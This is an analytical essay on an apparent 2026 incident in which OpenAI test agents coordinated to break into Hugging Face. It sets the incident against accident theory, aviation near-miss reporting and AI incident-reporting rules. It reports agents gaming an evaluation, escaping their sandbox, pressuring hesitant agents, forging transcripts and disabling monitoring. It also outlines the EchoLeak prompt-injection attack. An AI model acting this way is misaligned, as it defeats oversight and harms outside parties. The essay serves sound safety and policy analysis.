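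Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. It later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote the report. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed the figure of about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

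The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

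OpenAI has been fairly frank about its shortcomings. It had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the server failure in July did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in late May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues had found the same lack of clarity in companies' published frameworks.

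### Complex but loosely coupled

Perrow's first property was certainly present. The shared server did two jobs, like the heater in his example. It supplied the agents with software, and it was a safeguard because it spared them from needing to contact the public internet for that software. It then became their meeting place and their way out, much as the Fermi reactor's safety plate became the blockage.

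Training created a less obvious interaction. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through improvised channels. The leak in May may therefore have helped shape the model that escaped in July. A leak in a chemical plant can corrode a pipe, but it doesn't change how the next batch of chemicals behaves.

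The second property, tight coupling, is much harder to find. A test is about as loosely coupled as a technical activity can be, because no customer depends on it and staff can stop it. Perrow classed research and development firms as loosely coupled. The operators at Three Mile Island had a couple of hours to act, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the attack, and still had two weeks after the June alert. Events moved fast only after 8 July, when the agents were back on the internet and Hugging Face had become part of the system without knowing it.

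The danger was also comprehensible. In June, OpenAI's staff largely understood what was happening, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread the state of the reactor. The staff had identified the message board and seen that agents were using the server to move around the network, but they still let the test continue.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is close to Perrow's language. But all three had already occurred together in May, when agents kept trying tasks they could not complete and one asked the others for help, so the combination should not have been unexpected after that.

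By Perrow's own standard, the breach, like Challenger, was not a normal accident. Complexity explains how it started, but people had the time and the information to stop it. The Foundation for American Innovation could not have considered this, because its commentary came out on 17 August, nine days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. The commentary also did not cover how tightly coupled the system was.

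The commentary is mainly about what to do after an accident. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's experimental program, disabled about 10 per cent of the computers on the internet. The shock led to the founding of the first Computer Emergency Response Team, and the commentary expresses hope for a similar result this time. Perrow did consider that a society might prefer occasional accidents to rebuilding a technology, although the commentary says he never did. He compared each technology's capacity for catastrophe with what society would lose by doing without it, and concluded that he would abandon nuclear power but keep airliners and chemical plants and try to improve them.

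### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues argue that before a disaster, somebody usually knew of the hazard and the organisation did not act. They list six lessons that industries keep failing to learn. Their paper was published in July 2026, before the breach was known, so the breach is a fair test of their view.

| Lesson | Evidence from the breach | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Staff saw the message board in May and June but did not treat it as an emergency | Strong |
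| Incentives work against safety | The published reports do not discuss what anyone stood to gain or lose by stopping the test | Unknown |
| Permanent rush | Testing resumed two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over the server | Suggestive |
| Nobody wants bad news | The May sighting did not reach the leaders who needed it, but there is no evidence that anyone suppressed it | Weak |
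| Safe components do not make a safe system | The first message board needed no software flaw, but the later break-ins did | Partial |
| Blame passes to operators and users | OpenAI has not blamed its on-call staff | Poor |

The breach most closely matches what the sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about Challenger, called the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gets used to a fault because nothing bad has followed from it so far. AI developers are used to models cheating on tests, which OpenAI describes as a long-standing problem affecting all leading models. An agent that passed notes to get a better score could easily have looked like another case of such cheating.

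The attorney general alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If many of the incidents happened before July and did no harm, the decision in June is easier to understand but also more worrying, because it would mean that staff had come to see a loss of control as routine.

State lawyers blame OpenAI's internal culture. If they are right, the lessons about incentives and rushing apply, but the lawyers are arguing a case. OpenAI says its later pause in training came "at significant cost", which suggests that stopping earlier would also have had a cost. Nobody has published evidence that cost influenced the decision in June.

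The sixth lesson may apply here too, although the blame at Tempe fell on a person, the safety driver, and here it may fall on the AI agents. The attorney general objects to talk of "rogue" AI, which makes the agents sound like the culprits and draws attention away from the people who chose how to test them.

Kroll and colleagues' analysis shares a weakness with Perrow's. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a warning that somebody ignored. To judge the June decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that spring and how many came to nothing. The categories are also loosely defined. Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as an example of parts that worked as designed but interacted badly, which sounds like a normal accident, but Perrow classified it as a management failure.

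They write that letting people raise concerns is not enough unless the organisation has agreed in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. OpenAI now has a similar rule. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as severe enough, the responders would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it.

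### Barriers that something is trying to get past

OpenAI's agents kept trying to get past the barriers because they had a goal and thought that what was on the other side would achieve it. The water at Bhopal, by contrast, did not search for an open valve, and neither Perrow nor Kroll and colleagues built their arguments around a component that looks for a way out.

This changes the arithmetic of layers. Suppose three barriers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of giving way to any single attempt. One agent that tries each barrier once has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all three. If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only about one in 830,000. But if the first agent through a barrier tells the others how, then all 1,200 can move on to the next one. For $N$ agents with a chance $q$ each, the chance that at least one gets through a given barrier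 is

$$1-(1-q)^N = 1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70,$$

and the chance of passing all three is about $0.70^3$, or one in three. These figures are invented, and real agents make many attempts that are not independent. But they show why the message board mattered so much. A fourth barrier would make random failures a thousand times less likely to line up, but would cut the agents' chance of escape by only about 30 per cent.

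OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls, on the grounds that agents would have to get past all of them at once. But the agents in July could get past controls one at a time, recording how they had done it before working on the next.

An agent's reluctance can also serve as a barrier, and some agents refused to take part. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refusals offer little protection in a large group, because the willing agents can carry on without the others.

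The agents' persistence does give defenders more chances to detect them. A barrier that fails once in 1,000 attempts will usually stop hundreds of attempts first. If each blocked attempt raises an alarm that somebody acts on, the group is likely to be caught early. A corroding pipe provides no such warnings. However, this only works if the agents can't disable the alarm. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the attorney general's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

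### The investigation and an air-crash inquiry

OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail, as Platformer points out, and it invited the outside researchers in during its own inquiry. METR thinks this set an excellent precedent. But the process differed greatly from an investigation by the NTSB, the American board that examined the Tempe crash.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
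| Access | Can demand evidence by law | Six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 agent transcripts, all by invitation |
| Independence | A public body that writes its own conclusions | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates |
| Publication | The board publishes its findings and supporting evidence | OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
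| Time taken | 20 months for the Tempe crash | Four weeks |

The limits on scope weakened the investigation most. METR's researchers did not examine the events of May, OpenAI's handling of the warnings or its plans for preventing a repeat. The NTSB's strongest criticism at Tempe concerned the same kinds of subjects. Almost everything known about the breach's organisational causes comes from OpenAI itself. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the journalists Jackson and Ford (2026) found the new details scary but the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

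METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, since an airline cannot refuse an investigation.

Unlike a flight recorder, these agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small, successful forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but only someone with access to all of them could check. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

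Public officials have stronger powers but have struggled to get information. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, complained that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs (Casar, 2026). A Senate subcommittee opened an investigation in September (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). California served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that it received mostly public material and redacted documents (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

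A lawsuit can compel disclosure, but it also gives a company good reason to admit as little as possible. Nobody investigating the breach has both the NTSB's legal powers and its role of finding causes without assigning blame.

### A federal investigator for AI

In September 2026, experts called for a new federal agency, modeled on the NTSB, to fill this gap (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026)). They argued that luck had limited the harm so far and could not substitute for law. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had already proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017.

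After the breach, METR also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The White House has so far concentrated on getting companies to report incidents. In October, its AI task force put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

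One objection is that a weak board could be worse than none, because it would look like oversight. The United States set up a similar board for computer security in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB. It had no power to compel evidence, and some of its part-time members worked for technology companies. It still produced a report severely criticizing Microsoft in 2024. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. To do better, an AI board would need subpoena power, permanent staff and legal protection from dismissal.

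The Foundation for American Innovation has a different concern, that politicians will respond to accidents by banning kinds of experiment, which could hold back progress without making anyone safer. It would rather build a network that can respond when an experiment escapes. This is a good argument for emergency teams, but it isn't a reason to do without investigators. Aviation has both airport fire crews and crash investigators. The foundation also describes today's disclosure practices as voluntary and argues that trust has to be engineered. An investigator with legal powers could help with that.

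A more serious difficulty is that investigations may be too slow. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and one as slow as the Tempe inquiry might finish after the company had replaced the model several times. By then, technical findings about the old model could be of little use. Findings about the company would stay useful for longer, because whoever tests the next model will still need to know who can stop the test and whether a warning seen by one team reaches the people who can act on it.

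## Reporting near misses: from pilots to AI developers

Accident investigations usually start after somebody suffers a loss. Aviation also learns from near misses, which are much more common, by asking pilots and others to report them. People do not like telling a regulator about their own mistakes, so the United States set up a system that gives them good reasons to do it. Since the Hugging Face breach, governments have been asking AI developers for similar reports, but developers have fewer reasons than pilots to be candid.

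### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, after a misunderstanding between the pilot and air traffic control, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

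The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA receives the reports. The pilots' association AOPA describes this as a buffer between the people who report safety lapses and the people who police aviation.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes the event and gives a name and address on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

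The FAA offers protection in return. If it later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it may record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's licence, provided that:

- the reporter sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years

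By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, or 408 per working day. NASA had sent out 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so any fix depends on whoever receives the alert. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for part of a taxiway.

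The system has also led to broader changes. Its director, Linda Connell, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that the reports had produced the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans pilots from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight such as take-off and landing.

### Reports without a rate

In its early years, the system received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 8,841, 22 times as many. The number rose because there were more flights, more people had heard of the system, and they could file reports online, so it does not measure how dangerous flying had become. The number also fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

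To estimate the rate of near misses from reports, an analyst needs the number of flights and the share of near misses that people report. The FAA has good figures for flights, but nobody knows the share reported. That share probably varies with the type of event, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from filing a report than one who saw a confusing sign.

NASA tried to get round this problem by surveying pilots instead of waiting for them to report. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported that the attempt failed. Reviewers concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends in safety.

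Voluntary reports are still useful without a rate, because one accurate report of a misleading sign may be enough to get it fixed.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database applies the same idea to AI. It collects "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use, so that developers and others can learn from them. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. By mid-September 2026, the highest incident number was 1,697 and the highest report number was 7,977, though these are labels and not exact totals.

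Pilots use NASA's system to report events they took part in, many of which would never have made the news. The AI database relies mostly on press articles, so it leaves out most near misses. In one recent incident, software that transcribes medical appointments falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The incident entered the database after a broadcaster covered it, but a patient who never reads her notes would not know about such an error and so could not tell a journalist.

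The number of incidents is even harder to interpret than the number of pilots' reports. Let $U$ be the number of times people use AI in a year, $h$ the chance that a use causes harm, and $r$ the share of harms that reach the database. The expected number of entries is

$$C = U \times h \times r.$$

The database gives only $C$. Suppose the other numbers changed as follows between two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
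|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 5% |
| Entries in the database | 100 | 200 |

If AI use grows fivefold, harm per use falls by a fifth, and the share of harms reported halves, then total harm quadruples while the number of entries only doubles. The share reported could plausibly fall because journalists lose interest in a type of harm once it is common. A harm could therefore spread while the number of entries about it declined.

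The date of an entry can also mislead. In September 2026 the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested for using a network of licence-plate cameras to track his wife. News outlets had reported the arrest in October 2022. A chart of entries by month would therefore partly show when editors had time to add them, rather than when the incidents happened.

AI companies could supply one missing number by publishing how often people use their systems for particular purposes, but the reporting rate $r$ would still be unknown. Even Waymo, which publishes its mileage, had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

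The database is better evidence about the kinds of harm that occur. One well-documented entry shows that a harm is possible, and several similar ones show that it was not an isolated event. A hospital buying transcription software could search the database for past errors and add them to its hazard analysis, but it could not conclude that a product with no entries is safe.

### Finding the cause

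Press articles rarely contain enough detail to explain why an AI system went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for finding the causes, based on human-factors research, which traces accidents from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. The version used in aviation has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that make an unsafe act likely, and the unsafe act itself.

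Their own version has three categories. They tested it on EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak the recipient's private data.

| Category | What it covers | Possible cause in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code around the model | The code did not filter out the hidden instructions or block the leak |
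| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | Copilot had access to an inbox where an attacker could put instructions |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Copilot did not distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or did so but followed them anyway |

The four kinds of cognitive error come from a 2017 framework by Xing and colleagues. Ezell and colleagues use them to describe how an agent behaves, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

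The two possible errors in the last row need different fixes, and public information could not show which one occurred. Investigators would need the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep complete logs, records of changes to the model, and details of the tools it used. They suggest a limited default period for keeping logs, with extensions for risky uses. In 2025 Anthropic's default was 30 days, which may be too short for a harm that takes months to discover.

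Logs are not always enough to explain a near miss, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to falsify their records.

The method's three categories cover the agent's design, surroundings and behaviour, but they have no obvious place for a manager's decision to continue a test after a warning. In the original aviation version, an investigator would record that decision under supervision or organisational influences. An investigator who used only the new categories could explain in detail why OpenAI's agents tried to escape but say little about why nobody stopped them.

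### Reporting duties in December 2026

Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their test environments. States, the EU and federal officials have each set their own terms for reporting.

| Rule or request | What it covers | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
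| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force; the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August |
| White House task force | Security incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Demanded in October, with no stated penalty |
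| Practices from NIST and two security agencies | Loss of control over an agent, including near misses | None stated | Voluntary; published in October |

The task force made its demand after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that its statement gave no means of enforcement. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

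In November the task force changed its approach and urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the threat of punishment might discourage them from sharing information (Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The FAA accepted the same argument about pilots half a century earlier.

### How the rules handled the Hugging Face breach

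At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law covers a short list of events outside an evaluation, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, and nobody was physically hurt. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

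A shorter deadline would have made no difference. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met it.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents about their incidents, but the office judged these insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The EU therefore learned of the breach through an official channel and had the power to ask questions about it.

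It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify anyone of the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure, because the breach did not cause death, serious damage to property or the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. This uncertainty makes it easier for companies not to report incidents. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

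The voluntary American practices fit the breach best. As Hoefer explains, they define a "control incident" as a serious act that nobody told the agent to carry out and that undermines its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. By these definitions, OpenAI arguably had an incident to report in late May, when some agents first gained forbidden internet access. But a company can ignore the practices without breaking the law.

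### Why developers have less reason to report

Controllers can measure the distance between two aircraft that pass too close together. AI has no equivalent measure, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition even of an AI "incident". Its working definition includes events that could have caused harm but did not, which would cover every wrong dose that a chatbot suggested and a patient did not take. If a model answered 10 million medical questions a day and gave one dangerous answer in 100,000, this single use would produce 100 reportable events a day, compared with the roughly 400 reports a day that NASA's entire system handles.

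Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, and a report that explains how an agent escaped may reveal how the developer trains and tests its models. Several leading developers have agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Removing names from reports would do little to hide who filed them, because only a handful of companies run hundreds of advanced agents at once, whereas a report about a near miss at an airport could come from any of thousands of pilots.

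Many harms are also invisible to the people they affect. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually finds out, but patients could not see that a hospital's risk score had ranked them too low. Even developers can be slow to notice. In July 2026 an Anthropic model in testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect it until late September. Under any legal deadline that starts at discovery, those two months would not have counted.

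AI developers' lack of a licence may be the hardest difference to overcome. The FAA can make its bargain with pilots because it issues their licences and can choose not to suspend them. AI developers need no comparable licence, so no single authority can offer them the same protection. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. *SB 53* keeps incident reports out of California's public records, but this does not stop the attorney general from acting on them. The White House's advice on liability was addressed to federal agencies and does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

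SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). This is closer to the protection pilots get, because it covers individuals. But whistleblowers usually report an employer's wrongdoing, while many pilots report their own mistakes. An engineer who accidentally left a server exposed may still expect to be fired for admitting it.

In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested a substitute for the licence. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. They would then have something to lose by staying silent, but someone would have to judge their good faith without knowing what they had left out.

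### GovAI's remedies

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Two would close the gap in California's law by making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face, which announced that it had been attacked when OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own test.

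The other two recommendations are closest to NASA's system. Governments would try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, regulators would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. Requiring fixes goes further than NASA can, since NASA has no power to make anyone act on an alert.

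Safe harbours could protect negligent companies. The FAA limits this risk by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and an AI version could do the same. OpenAI would then have had no protection for the attack on Hugging Face, but might have had some for reporting the internet access in May. With a 10-day deadline, that report would have arrived about a month before the attack. It might not have prevented anything, because OpenAI's staff had similar information in June and let the test continue. But an outsider with no stake in the test could have asked why it was still running.

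A general duty to report near misses is harder to defend. NASA's system is voluntary, which suits events that only the reporter may recognise as dangerous. If a vague duty carried penalties, companies might report everything to be safe, or ask lawyers to write reports that admit nothing. A better rule would require reports of a few events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent reaching a network it was meant to be cut off from, and leave the rest to a voluntary channel with legal protection. Some companies would still not report other near misses, but regulators would be able to read the reports they received.

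An account of how agents got past a barrier may help other developers strengthen theirs, but it may also help an attacker. NASA publishes most of its findings because few people would use them to cause a runway collision. A similar system for AI would probably need to send some warnings only to the companies that can act on them.

### Reports from everyone else

The new state laws apply to the largest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that identifies dangerous systems by the computing power used to train them may miss a small model with broad access to other computers. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently a system acts, where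 people use it and what tools it has.

They also point out that the developer of a downloadable model often cannot see what happens to it after release. Reports would have to come from others in the supply chain, such as the company that builds an agent on the model and the business that uses the agent.

Extending a legal duty to all of these people would be expensive and hard to enforce. A small firm may not have anyone who can reconstruct what an agent did, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home will not file a report. One faulty model could also produce thousands of reports from different users. NASA faces a smaller version of this problem and combines reports about the same event into one record, but matching reports about a model is harder when each user describes a different conversation.

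A voluntary channel would avoid most of the cost to small firms. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports cheaper to file and agreeing on standards for their contents. SB 53 already lets the public report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only about potential critical safety incidents. If a clinic caught its chat system giving a wrong dose, the error would fall far below that threshold, even if hundreds of other clinics used the same model. A system like NASA's could accept the clinic's report and warn the others.
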